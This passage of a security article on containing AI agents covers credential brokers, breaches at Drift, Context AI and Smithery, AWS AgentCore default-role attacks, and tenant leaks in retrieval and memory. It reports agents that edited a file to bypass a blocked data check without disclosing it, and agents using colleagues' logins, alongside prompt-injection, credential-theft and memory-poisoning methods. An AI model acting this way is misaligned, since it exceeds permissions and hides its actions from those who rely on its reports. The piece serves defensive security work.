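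Preventing token theft still helps, because a thief can keep using a copied token after the agent has stopped. Someone who can only steer the agent has to send every request through the broker, which can record it, refuse it or end the session.

Another reason Anthropic gives for moving tokens out of the agent's reach, instead of just narrowing their permissions, is that narrowing relies on an assumption about what a model can't do with a limited token, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve. This is a good argument for a broker, but it also applies to the actions a broker performs on request. A more capable model that someone has steered will find more uses for the same permitted actions, so the broker's permissions need narrowing as well.

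### Permission per agent

In LangSmith, a connection to an outside service belonged to the user, not to a particular agent. If a user had connected six services, including mail and file storage, someone who hijacked an agent that only suggests restaurants could have reached her mail and files. If permissions had been set for each agent, the restaurant agent might have had access only to her calendar.

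Anthropic's vaults fall between these arrangements. A vault belongs to a user, and the developer chooses which vaults to attach to a session. For tools connected through MCP, an agent uses a stored credential only if its definition lists the matching tool server. A developer could also keep a separate vault for each of Ann's agents. Benkovich and Valkov instead put the secrets and the list of reachable services in each agent's definition, so an administrator can review them before the agent runs.

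The drawback is that Ann has to decide on access again for every agent. Some people will grant everything just to finish the setup. A sensible default would be to give a new agent no access to existing connections and ask the user for each one when a task first needs it.

### Limits on actions, destinations and spending

A broker can also limit an agent's access to what each action needs. *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes Hartman's proposal for this, a draft standard submitted to the IETF. The example is an agent that reads a company's cloud measurements, queries a database, opens a support ticket and notifies staff on Slack. Such an agent would usually hold four long-lived credentials throughout. Under Hartman's design, it asks the broker before each action and gets a token for that action alone. The token for reading measurements lasts 60 seconds and works only for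 that agent.

In Hartman's design, someone who copies the agent's current token while it reads the measurements can't move on to the database, because the database token doesn't exist yet. Hartman argues that the same is true of someone who hijacks the agent at that point, but a hijacker who is still steering the agent can have it ask for the database token next. The broker would have to recognise that the request didn't fit the task, and the agent itself submits the description of what it needs. The broker also compares requests with the agent's normal behaviour, which should catch a restaurant agent that suddenly requests payroll records but may miss a hijacker's database query if the agent normally makes one every hour.

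Fixed limits are less flexible but easier to rely on. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, so that the broker could offer Ann's morning-plan agent only the read credential.

A vault's list of approved addresses controls where the key may go, but not where the agent sends what it has read with that key, so the sandbox also needs a list of addresses it may contact. An approved address may still be too broad. Ann's folder and an attacker's folder on the same file-sharing service have the same web address up to the account name, so a rule that checks only the host can't allow one without allowing the other.

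For actions that are expensive or hard to undo, the broker can wait for a person's approval. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for actions including transfers, deletions, publication, bulk exports and permission changes. Hartman proposes three levels: automatic approval for routine reading, a notification that someone answers later for moderate risks, and immediate approval with a second login factor for destructive changes. The request should reach Ann outside the agent's conversation and show exactly what the broker will send, since a hijacked agent could describe a deletion as routine cleanup.

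Requiring approval also means that an overnight task may have to wait until morning. That delay is acceptable for a bank transfer but not for each of 40 calendar entries, so the operator has to keep the list of actions that need approval short enough that people still read the requests.

### When one service holds everyone's tokens

A broker protects credentials from the agent by collecting them in a separate store. On a shared platform, that store may hold the tokens of thousands of customers, and an intruder who reaches it doesn't need to hijack any agent to get them.

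Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce databases and other services. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. In August, the intruder used them to copy customers' data. The chatbot's model played no part in this, and the intruder didn't have to break into any customer's own systems.

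The figure of more than 700 companies comes from Google's Austin Larsen, who described them to CyberScoop as "potentially impacted". Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruder searched the copied records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers had put such secrets, which could be used for further thefts, in places like support requests. Kolhe notes that the material exposed at Cloudflare included 104 API tokens.

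The known damage also grew as the investigation went on. Salesloft first indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had given Drift an API key had to cancel it themselves at each service.

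Salesloft gave customers the internet addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from, so they could search their logs. If the connected services had accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses, they would have refused the intruder's connections from anonymising networks and rented servers. This would not have stopped someone working from inside Drift's own systems.

Context AI offered a workspace where agents could build documents and act in a person's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, wasn't a customer, but one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder entered Context AI's AWS environment in March 2026, probably took some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace.

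According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, followed by their Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that held customers' environment variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The intruder decrypted variables that some customers had not marked, and Vercel warned that these might include API keys and database passwords. It told customers to replace exposed keys before deleting a project, because a key keeps working after the project is deleted.

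In their notices, Context AI points out that Vercel's settings let an employee grant such broad access, while Vercel traces the incident to Context AI. Both are right. Vercel could have prevented staff from granting that much access, and a stolen token limited to one folder would have been much less useful to the attacker. Context AI detected the intrusion in March but only concluded in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that tokens had probably been stolen too.

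Smithery, which hosts MCP tool servers, also held many keys in one place. It built and ran code that customers submitted. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting*, published in October 2025, explains that a customer could set the build process to use files from outside their project. One of those files held Smithery's login token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran its machines. Smithery needed the token only for storing software packages, but the token also let its holder run commands on those machines.

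The account contained 3,243 applications, most of them customers' tool servers and some parts of Smithery itself. Researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, recorded the traffic to one server and saw a client's API key in it. They concluded that an attacker could have done the same across the platform. GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and completed its fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

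These cases are a real objection to central stores, but a hosted platform would still have the problem without a broker. An agent that works while Ann sleeps needs stored access to her accounts, so the provider has to keep her token somewhere. Hartman would split the broker into one part that decides on requests and another that holds the credentials. An intruder in the first part would then find no credentials, but one who could read the store could still copy them without approval.

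A company can instead run the broker itself. Anthropic lets customers who host their own sandboxes also run the proxy that replaces the placeholders with the real keys, so a breach at the provider won't necessarily expose them. The company then has to maintain the proxy and watch for tampering with its software. In March 2026, attackers used a software supply-chain attack to compromise LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of businesses use to hold keys for AI services. Hartman reports that the attackers collected cloud credentials, database passwords and AI service keys.

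## How one compromised agent reaches the others in the same account

A broker can keep Ann's calendar token away from her agent, but an agent in a cloud runtime usually also has temporary credentials from the cloud company for its execution role, the set of cloud permissions it runs with. The agent needs these credentials to load its memory, write its logs and call the model. Two teams of researchers found that the default role on Amazon's platform for agents also gave an agent access to the other agents its operator ran there.

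The company in the earlier example has a public enquiries agent and a payroll agent. If someone hijacks the enquiries agent, the damage depends largely on whether they can then reach the payroll agent.

### What a separate machine protects

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and the network. A microVM, or small virtual machine, has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose neighbouring microVMs.

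Containers on the same machine may share access to its credential service as well as its kernel. Sweet Security, a cloud security company, describes an attack on ECS, Amazon's service for running containers, in which one container obtained the credentials of a different task on the same machine. Without breaking out of its container, the attacking code reached the machine's credential service and used it to impersonate the software that manages the tasks. Amazon's activity log then attributed requests made with the stolen credentials to the task they belonged to. Sweet Security advises keeping powerful tasks off machines that also run untrusted ones, or using a service that gives each task a microVM.

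AWS's agent runtime, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, already uses microVMs. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each user session gets its own microVM, with its own processor share, memory and files, and AWS destroys it when the session ends. Programs sometimes escape from containers and virtual machines, but the attacks on AgentCore described below didn't need an escape.

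They didn't need one because most of an agent is stored somewhere other than the machine it runs on.

| Part of the payroll agent | Where it is | What keeps the enquiries agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Files and processes of a running session | Its microVM | The microVM |
| Program code and built-in settings | An image (a packaged copy of the program) in the company's registry | Permissions |
| Conversations and long-term memory | A memory store run by AWS | Permissions |
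| Keys for outside services | A secrets store run by AWS | Permissions |
| The ability to start the agent | An AWS service that takes requests over the network | Permissions |

### What the execution role allows

A role lists actions and the resources they apply to. When an AWS service receives a request, it checks whether the sender's role allows the requested action on the requested resource. A role can name one resource exactly or use an asterisk, called a wildcard, which matches every name. Suppose the enquiries agent's role allows it to read and write memory.

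| Request sent with the enquiries agent's credentials | Role names only the enquiries memory | Role has a wildcard for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Read the enquiries agent's memory | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the payroll agent's memory | Refused | Allowed |
| Write to the payroll agent's memory | Refused | Allowed |

The results are the same wherever the payroll agent is running, and even if it isn't running at all. By default, they are also the same if an attacker copies the enquiries agent's credentials and sends requests from a laptop. With the wildcard, an attacker can read the payroll conversations even when every microVM is working correctly.

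The role also stays the same from one session to the next. AWS explains that an execution role covers everything the agent does, and that the runtime's settings can't narrow it for a single call. The agent therefore has the same cloud permissions when it tells a visitor the opening hours as when it helps a member of staff with a refund.

### The default role in Amazon's toolkit

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined AgentCore's starter toolkit. With one command, the toolkit creates a runtime for the agent, a memory store, a registry entry for its code and an execution role. Unit 42 found that the role used wildcards instead of naming the agent's own resources, and called the result "Agent God Mode". The findings became public in April 2026, according to the cloud company Aviatrix.

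An agent with this role could download any image in the account's registry, including images of programs unrelated to agents. It could start any other agent, so an agent built for harmless tasks could send instructions to one with administrative powers. It could also read and change any agent's memory if it knew the memory's ID.

The role also covered code interpreters, which are sandboxes where an agent runs code that the model has written. Each interpreter has its own execution role, and code sent to it runs with that role's permissions, whichever agent sent it. An attacker who controlled a weak agent could therefore carry out another confused deputy attack by listing the interpreters in the account, picking one with a powerful role and running code there.

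Unit 42 then combined these permissions. Using one agent's role, the team obtained a login for the registry, downloaded another agent's image and found the ID of that agent's memory in a text file. The ID was all the team still needed to read the agent's conversation history or plant false entries in it. Like the user IDs at LangSmith, it was never meant to be a secret. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* repeats the attack and retrieves the victim agent's conversation history with a single request for stored events. It also notes that downloading the image and finding the ID both look like legitimate activity, so monitoring is likely to miss them.

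All of this assumes the attacker already controls one agent. Unit 42 didn't examine how an attacker might gain that control, which a reader could reasonably have assumed was the hard part.

### From one chat message to every agent

Zenity Labs showed that a single chat message to a public-facing agent was enough to start the attack. Its AgentCorruption series, listed in its *Security Research* index, begins with that message and goes on to what the agent's default role could do. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the attack and its history, based on Zenity's account, which was published on 8 October 2026.

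Each AgentCore microVM contains a credential service at a fixed address inside the machine. The service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role, so developers don't have to store a permanent key in the agent's image. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch the contents of that address and send them to a server the researchers controlled, and it did. An agent with a tool for running commands did the same.

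The credentials worked outside the platform, so the researchers no longer needed the agent. Using only a permission to list logs, they listed every agent in the region and the memory IDs. Unit 42 had needed to search an image for such an ID. The researchers downloaded the agents' images, called internal agents that were not meant to be public, and read private conversations from all users and sessions. They also retrieved API keys and OAuth secrets for outside services connected to the agents. A broker that keeps its keys in a secrets store doesn't protect them if the agent's role can open that store.

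The longest-lasting change was to memory. The researchers wrote entries in other agents' long-term memory that told each agent to fetch a page under the researchers' control before every answer and follow the instructions there. Cornelißen notes that poisoned memory remains after stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. Whoever controls the page can also change the instructions at any time without accessing AWS again. To an employee, the agent would still seem to be the company's trusted one.

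The attack could reach only one AWS customer's agents, within the same account and region. Zenity states this limit in the headline of its announcement. Unit 42 refers to every agent in the account and doesn't mention a regional limit, but neither team reached another AWS customer's agents.

That is less reassuring when the customer is itself a hosting company. One AWS guide describes a software company whose customer-service agents work for several large businesses. If that company kept all its clients' agents in one account with the default role, a visitor chatting with one client's agent could have reached another client's conversations. The software company would have to notify all its clients, though AWS would count only one affected customer.

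### Reports and changes

Most of the dates below come from Unit 42's disclosure timeline and from Zenity's timeline as Cornelißen reports it. The month Unit 42's findings became public comes from Aviatrix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the broad default role to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can be made to fetch its own credentials |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
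| 28 January | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| 14 February | AgentCore switches to version 2 of the credential service, and all newly deployed agents start with it |
| 25 February | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the default role is unchanged |
| April | Unit 42's findings become public |
| 12 April | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
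| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

AWS made the narrower role available between 22 June and 29 September, at least seven months and possibly more than ten after Unit 42's report. By 29 September, an agent with the default role could no longer start other agents, read private conversations or open the secrets store, and AWS had narrowed other permissions too.

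The February change addressed the attack by chat message. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that version 2 releases nothing until the caller makes a separate request, of a different type, for a session token. An agent whose only tool fetches ordinary web pages can't make that request, but a patient attacker could persuade an agent that can run commands to complete both steps. AWS still warns that any code or person inside the microVM can obtain the role's credentials.

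Other routes to those credentials have turned up since. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two flaws in AgentCore's developer kit that could let attackers run commands in the sandbox and reach AWS credentials. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) covers what appear to be the same flaws, credits the Phantom Labs team at the security company BeyondTrust with finding them, and describes an attack that needed only the name of a software package. AWS can fix each of these routes, but because it can't know how many others there are, narrowing the role is still needed to limit the damage from all of them.

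Operators with older agents should check those agents' roles, because roles are stored in the customer's account and a new template doesn't normally change the ones an earlier version created.

### Whether AWS was at fault

AWS doesn't accept that the behaviour was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS had already told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS gives the same warning in its guidance, under which it is responsible for securing the microVMs and the infrastructure beneath them, and customers are responsible for access controls and preventing prompt injection.

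Much of this is fair. AWS kept its customers isolated from one another, as it promised. Its ordinary rented servers give credentials to the programs on them in a similar way, so an experienced cloud engineer should have known that anyone who takes over the program gets its role. And a company that gave a public agent the default role after AWS warned against it ignored clear advice.

"Documented" is an overstatement, though. Unit 42 says AWS added the warning to the toolkit's documentation after Unit 42 reported its findings, so it didn't help anyone who had already followed the instructions. AWS also described the toolkit as something "you can use to deploy AI agents", which suggests it wasn't meant only for tests.

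People also tend to keep a default that works. An overly broad role produces no error, just as Moltbook's missing database rule produced none, and a prototype can quickly go into public use with that role still in place. Unit 42 doesn't say how many production agents kept the default role.

For memory, images, interpreters and other agents, the toolkit's role also did roughly the opposite of what AWS itself advises. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describe instructions in a prompt as suggestions and "default-deny" as the real control. Default-deny means that an agent may do nothing until someone specifically allows it.

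The toolkit could presumably have named each agent's own memory store and registry entry in its role instead of using wildcards, since it creates all three in the same run. AWS eventually narrowed the role. Whatever legal weight its warning carries, only AWS could correct the default for every new agent at once, while each customer who relied on the warning had to notice it, understand it and write a replacement role.

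Zenity and Palo Alto Networks both sell products for securing agents on AgentCore, so they have something to gain from a harsher reading. But the dispute is over what to call the finding. AWS hasn't denied that the default role allowed what the researchers did. It told Unit 42 that the role is flat and doesn't follow least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

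### A shared code file in Google's Dialogflow CX

Agents can be linked even if none of them has a broad role. In July 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed "Rogue Agent", a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. All the agents in a project used the same code file, which linked them. A project is Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources, roughly equivalent to an AWS account.

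In general, anyone who can change a file that every agent runs can change what every agent does. Suppose the enquiries agent and the payroll agent each have a narrow role, but both load the same helper file at the start of a conversation. An intruder who can rewrite that file through the enquiries agent doesn't need permission to open payroll's records, because the payroll agent will run the intruder's code with its own permissions the next time someone uses it.

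An operator who reviews only the roles would miss this, so the review also has to cover anything that one agent can write and another later runs or obeys, such as shared code, settings and memory. Each agent should get its own copy of these, or a read-only copy that only the company's release process can replace.

### Fifty agents with one role or fifty

Suppose a company has 50 agents, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that all 50 get through the year safely is 0.99^50, or about 60.5 per cent, so the chance that an attacker compromises at least one is about 39.5 per cent.

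If all 50 agents share a role that covers every agent, an attacker who compromises one can compromise them all. The company then has a 39.5 per cent chance of losing all 50, and the expected loss is 50 × 0.395, or about 20 agents. If each agent has its own narrow role, compromising one doesn't compromise the others, and the expected loss is 50 × 0.01, or half an agent.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one agent is compromised | Chance of losing all 50 | Expected number lost |
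|---|---|---|---|
| One role covering all 50 | 39.5% | 39.5% | About 20 |
| Five roles, each covering ten agents | 39.5% | About 1 in 125,000 | 4.8 |
| Fifty separate roles | 39.5% | Practically zero | 0.5 |

The chance of at least one break-in is the same in every row, because separate roles don't keep an intruder out of the first agent. A company that adopts them will have just as many incidents, but much smaller ones. The middle row is for companies unwilling to write 50 roles, and shows that five roles remove about three-quarters of the expected loss.

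In practice, the risks to each agent aren't independent, because fifty agents built from one template, with the same model and tools, will tend to be hijacked by the same message. In the extreme case, where a message hijacks either all of them or none, the expected loss is half an agent under any arrangement of roles, because the attacker can hijack each agent directly. The fortyfold gain from separate roles is therefore an upper limit. A company is most likely to come close to it if its agents differ from each other or if outsiders can talk to only a few of them.

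### How to contain a compromised agent

Each agent should have its own role that names only that agent's resources. AWS recommends starting with no permissions and adding what each task requires. It also offers a tool that drafts a role from the agent's logged activity. The draft is a good starting point, but a month of logs will leave out a task the agent performs once a year and will include anything it should never have been doing. AWS also suggests a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do even if someone later loosens the role itself.

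Under AWS's guidance, an agent's role should also carry no more privileges than the people or programs that can call it. Anonymous visitors have no privileges in the company's account, so an agent that answers them should have almost none. The enquiries agent needs to call a model, use its own memory and write its own logs. If it must look up an order, it can call a small service that checks who is asking and returns one order at a time.

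Agents worth attacking can have their own protection. A policy attached to the payroll agent can list who may call it and explicitly deny everyone else. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere, so even if someone later put a wildcard in the enquiries agent's role, that agent still couldn't call the payroll agent.

AWS describes how a running agent can request temporary credentials for a more limited role before a particular task. This helps against accidental errors, but a hijacked agent can skip the request and use the broader role it started with. A program outside the agent should choose the narrower role and give the agent only those credentials.

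Companies can also put a gateway, a checkpoint for requests, in front of an agent and set rules there for who may call the agent. AWS warns that these rules are worthless if callers can bypass the gateway, so the agent has to refuse requests that don't come through it. A gateway can also bring back the original problem, because each AgentCore gateway runs under a single role, according to AWS. A company that puts all 50 agents' tools behind one gateway may end up with one role that covers everything.

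#### No route to the credential service

An agent can't leak credentials that its tools can't reach, so AWS advises developers to check whether an agent's network tools can call addresses inside the machine, and to block any the tools don't need. Such a filter would have stopped the simplest version of Zenity's attack. But Zenity, as Cornelißen quotes it, considers the missing isolation a fault of the platform, because anything in the microVM that can send traffic can reach the credential service. A filter on the web tool would not stop an agent from reaching that service through a tool that runs commands.

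Splitting the agent across two machines is safer. One machine holds the role's credentials and runs only code the developers wrote. The other, which has no role or credential service, fetches web pages and runs whatever code the model writes. When the second machine needs to make an AWS request, it sends the request to a broker, which checks and signs it. The broker has to do the signing itself because a placeholder key doesn't work for AWS requests. This setup adds a machine, a delay and more maintenance. For an agent that only answers questions from a fixed set of documents, removing the web and command tools would be simpler and at least as safe.

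#### Limits on outgoing traffic

Zenity's test agent sent its credentials to a server on the internet. In AgentCore, an operator can place agents in a private network and list the destinations they may contact. A short list would have blocked that transfer and stopped agents with poisoned memory from fetching the attacker's page.

The list has to cover more than web traffic. In an earlier study of AgentCore's code interpreter, Unit 42 bypassed the sandbox by hiding data in DNS lookups, which computers use to find internet addresses. An attacker chatting with the agent may not need the network at all, because the agent can put the credentials in its reply. Scanning replies for anything resembling a key will catch careless attempts, but an attacker can ask the agent to spell the key backwards.

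Operators can make stolen credentials less useful by adding a condition that limits the role to requests from the company's own network. An attacker who copied the credentials to a laptop could not use them from there. The attacker could still send requests through the compromised agent, but this is slower and leaves the operator a chance to shut the agent down.

#### Separate accounts for public and internal agents

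A wildcard in an AWS role normally grants access only within the same account. To let one account's agent call an agent in another, an administrator has to explicitly grant permission on both the agent being called and the endpoint through which callers reach it. If the enquiries agent and payroll had been in separate accounts, an intruder using the default role could have reached the other public agents but nothing in the payroll account.

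Moving the public-facing agents to a separate account also reduces the expected loss. Suppose that only five of the 50 agents talk to the public, that each of them has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, and that attackers can't reach the other 45 directly. The chance that at least one of the five is compromised is then 41 per cent. If all 50 agents share one account and one role, the expected loss is about 20 agents. Moving the five to their own account reduces it to about two, even if they still share a carelessly configured role. Giving each of the five its own role as well reduces it to 0.5.

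Separate accounts are a good place to start because they depend less than any of the other measures on someone writing permissions correctly. They do complicate work that crosses between the two accounts. If staff want enquiries to become payroll or refund tasks automatically, someone has to build a channel for that, and the internal agent will then read text that came from a stranger. The channel should carry only a few fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, and no free text.

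## Keeping one customer's data and memory out of another's agent

Separate cloud roles and accounts protect customers whose data is in separate stores. Many providers instead keep all customers' documents, conversations and memories in a few shared databases, because separate databases for each customer are expensive. The provider's own software can then read everything and must select the right customer's records on every request. A mistake in that selection can give one customer's data to another, even if nobody attacks the platform.

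### Why similarity search ignores ownership

Agents often search documents by meaning. The platform converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the agent's question the same way and returns the closest passages, but the embeddings don't record who owns each passage.

Suppose that two opposing law firms, North and South, share a store, and a lawyer at North asks her agent what settlement to expect in their case. The scores here are invented:

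| Passage | Owner | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Memo on the lowest offer South's client would accept | South | 0.94 |
| Draft settlement letter | South | 0.91 |
| Notes from a call with North's client | North | 0.83 |
| Summary of the claim | North | 0.78 |

If the search returns the two best matches, North's lawyer gets two of South's confidential documents. The risk is greatest between customers who work on the same subjects, who are often competitors.

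Arceo and Narsing (2026) formalize the missing condition in *Securing the Agent*. When user u asks question q, a search should return document d only if relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit, where θ is the relevance threshold and P is the access policy.

The researchers tested such a policy in OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. The policy compares a user's attributes, such as team or project, with those attached to each document when it was stored. The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. For every configuration, the researchers sent 300 questions from users about their own tenant's documents, 300 probes from users about another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injections.

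| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that returned another tenant's text | 98–100% | 0% |
| Injections that returned another tenant's text | 62–80% | 0% |
| Time added to each search | None | About 19 milliseconds |

Checking the user's login took most of the 19 milliseconds, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. The injections failed because the model never received the other tenants' text and so could not reveal it.

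The filter leaked nothing, as a correct filter should. That result depends on the login service matching each user to the right tenant, every document being labeled with the right owner, and the database applying the filter correctly. The filter also leaked nothing when it ran on the customer's side, but it has to run on the provider's server because a customer could alter their own software to skip it. Running the agent's whole loop on the server added about three seconds per request.

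Filtering only after the search can leave a customer with too few results. In the law firm example, if the platform finds the two best matches and then removes them because both belong to South, North's lawyer gets nothing. Arceo and Narsing tested a database that could only filter this way. Nothing leaked, but the search found less of what it should have as the store grew: everything with 100 passages, 10 per cent with 1,000 and 0.2 per cent with 50,000. Databases that filter during the search avoid this problem.

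### Conversation history, memory and cached results

Any text that a platform stores for reuse can reach the wrong person in a similar way. The platform may check permissions when it fetches a document for a conversation but not when it reloads that conversation the next day. An employee who leaves a project on Tuesday can still question the agent about documents it read on Monday. Arceo and Narsing recommend rechecking authorisation at every turn.

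Agents usually search long-term memory by similarity too. In the attack on Amazon's AgentCore, intruders needed cloud permissions to read other agents' memories, but a badly designed memory search can return such memories even when nobody asks for them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced leaks between invented users to searches of a shared memory. Giving each user a separate store blocked the leak, as did filtering by owner or checking each entry's owner before the agent saw it.

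Caches are easier to overlook. To save time, a platform may keep the result of a tool call and reuse it when the same call is repeated. If it files the result under "list today's orders" without recording whose orders they are, Ben may get Ann's list. The label must therefore include the customer's and user's IDs.

One customer's data can leak to another even when the application's own code is correct. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a 2023 fault in a library that ChatGPT relied on. A cancelled request left data in a shared connection, and the next user to get that connection received it. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked over nine hours.

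### Letting the model name the customer

Many tools take the customer's identity as an argument. A hotel system might offer a tool that lists reservations for the hotel named in the call, after checking that the user may see that hotel. This works for an ordinary program, because its code determines which hotel it requests. In an agent, the model writes the argument, and anything the model reads can influence what it writes.

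Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, examine this problem in hotel software that their organisation runs. A stochastic deputy is a confused deputy with three properties: it has more authority than its current task needs, it uses that authority unpredictably, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. They argue that a tool shouldn't let such a program name the customer, because nobody can guarantee that it will name the right one. The tool should instead take the customer's identity from a signed credential that the model can't change.

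Suppose Carla manages three hotels, Dune, Palm and Reef, and is working on Dune. Her agent reads a guest's note telling it to fetch Reef's reservations too, and it does.

| Step | The model names the hotel | The credential names the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | get_reservations(hotel, limit) | get_reservations(limit) |
| The model's call | get_reservations(Reef, 20) | get_reservations(20) |
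| The server's check | May Carla see Reef? Yes | Which hotel is in the signed credential? Dune |
| Result | Reef's reservations | Dune's reservations |

The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In some trials, a user who had access to three hotels and was working on one asked the agent to compare it with another. When the hotel was passed as an argument, agents attempted the comparison in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied the data every time. In the other 15 trials, all with GPT-5.6 models, the agents declined.

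Without the argument, the tool refused every request for another hotel's data in 56 trials. Even so, 12 agents got the data by using the command line to edit or replace the ordinary file where the test kept the current hotel's name. Eleven of them ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one on GPT-5.4 mini, and none mentioned the change in its answer. Removing the argument does not protect the data if the agent can rewrite whatever replaces it. The production system uses a signed token, and its server rejected all seven missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials that the researchers tried.

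The danger is narrower than the experiment may suggest. Carla was entitled to see all three hotels, and the ordinary check would have blocked access to a fourth. If a user can access only one customer's data, checking the argument correctly already limits the agent to that data. Removing the argument still helps, because a developer with dozens of tools may forget the check in one of them. It matters more for people whose credentials cover many customers, such as accountants or a provider's support staff.

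The paper's formal guarantee is also weaker than the result in the table. It covers only data from outside Carla's three hotels, which her agent will never see, and the ordinary check already ensures that. When an agent has to work on one of several hotels, the design again lets the model choose which one, through a separate tool. To confine the agent to Dune, the platform has to let Carla pick the hotel somewhere the model can't make the choice, then issue a credential for Dune alone.

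### The cost of filtering by a set of owners

If Carla's credential lists several hotels, the database has to find rows belonging to any of them. An index lets it go straight to one hotel's rows. But if the query uses a function to check each row's hotel against the list, the database has to read the whole index.

Baig and colleagues solved this by turning the list into a small temporary table. The database takes each hotel from that table and looks it up in the index. They compared the methods on a large table with a list of three hotels:

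| How the query uses the list | Median time |
|---|---|
| A function tests every row | 5,781 ms |
| The database looks up each hotel from a temporary table | 101 ms |
| The application writes the hotels into the query | 81 ms |

The temporary table made the query 57 times as fast as the function did. Writing the hotels into the query was slightly faster, but the application then has to add the filter every time. With the temporary table, the database can apply the filter, so no tool can leave it out. This helps only if the table being queried has an index on the hotel, and about a fifth of the tables checked did not.

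The production system still relied on the application, because changing its main database needed approval. In that system, a query for ten hotels took 1.1 seconds, but one for 15 took 10 seconds because the database switched to a different index. The temporary-table method took 0.9 seconds for ten hotels and 1.5 seconds for 20. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a missing index, which they haven't yet been able to add and test. These figures come from one MySQL system, so another system may slow down at a different number of hotels, or not at all.

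Every table in a query needs to be filtered by customer, not just the main one. When a guest returns, for example, a reservation at one hotel may point to a guest record that a different hotel created. In the worst case the researchers found, 15.7 per cent of rows pointed across such a boundary, and the records they inspected held names and phone numbers. Row-level security, which Moltbook's database lacked, can apply these filters in PostgreSQL and SQL Server, but MySQL has no built-in equivalent.

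Applications usually keep database connections open and reuse them, which can undo all of this. A connection that still carries Carla's list of hotels would give the next user her access. The researchers opened a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds over their private network, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the list each time, but they haven't built this because a faulty reset would leak data without producing an error.

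### When colleagues share one agent

Filters between customers don't separate people within one company who share an agent and its memory. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory of 763 logins from 99 simulated users. For 84.7 per cent of the apps that a task required, a search of that memory gave the agent five notes that included someone else's login.

Agents seldom used these logins, doing so in at most 3 of 60 runs when the notes were in the memory's normal wording. The researchers then replaced the user's own login with a colleague's, presented as the user's record. All seven models tested used the colleague's login in 80 to 94 per cent of runs, and changed something in the colleague's account in up to 43 per cent. This setup was deliberately unfavourable, and misuse almost disappeared when the researchers put the user's own login back beside the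 colleague's.

Checking only whether the agent completed its task would miss some of this harm, because 29 of the runs that involved misuse passed the benchmark's official test. In one of them, the agent ignored a label naming the login's owner and bought earbuds with that person's saved card.

Naming a login's owner in the same sentence as the login reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. But much of the misuse returned when the researchers wrongly named the current user as the owner. An owner's name is therefore useful only if the platform takes it from a verified login. Even then, the colleague's password is still in the model's context, and only separate stores removed it.

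An agent can also apply one user's habits to another user's requests. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how many patients a hospital had "last year", meaning the past 12 months. The agent remembers this definition and uses it for a colleague who means the calendar year. The colleague gets a wrong number with no sign that anything has changed.

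The researchers wrote 34 such habits and tested them on tasks that GPT-4o had completed correctly without them. They also tried having a model remove personal conventions from each interaction before it was stored.

| Shared data | Results changed by a colleague's habit | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| Simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

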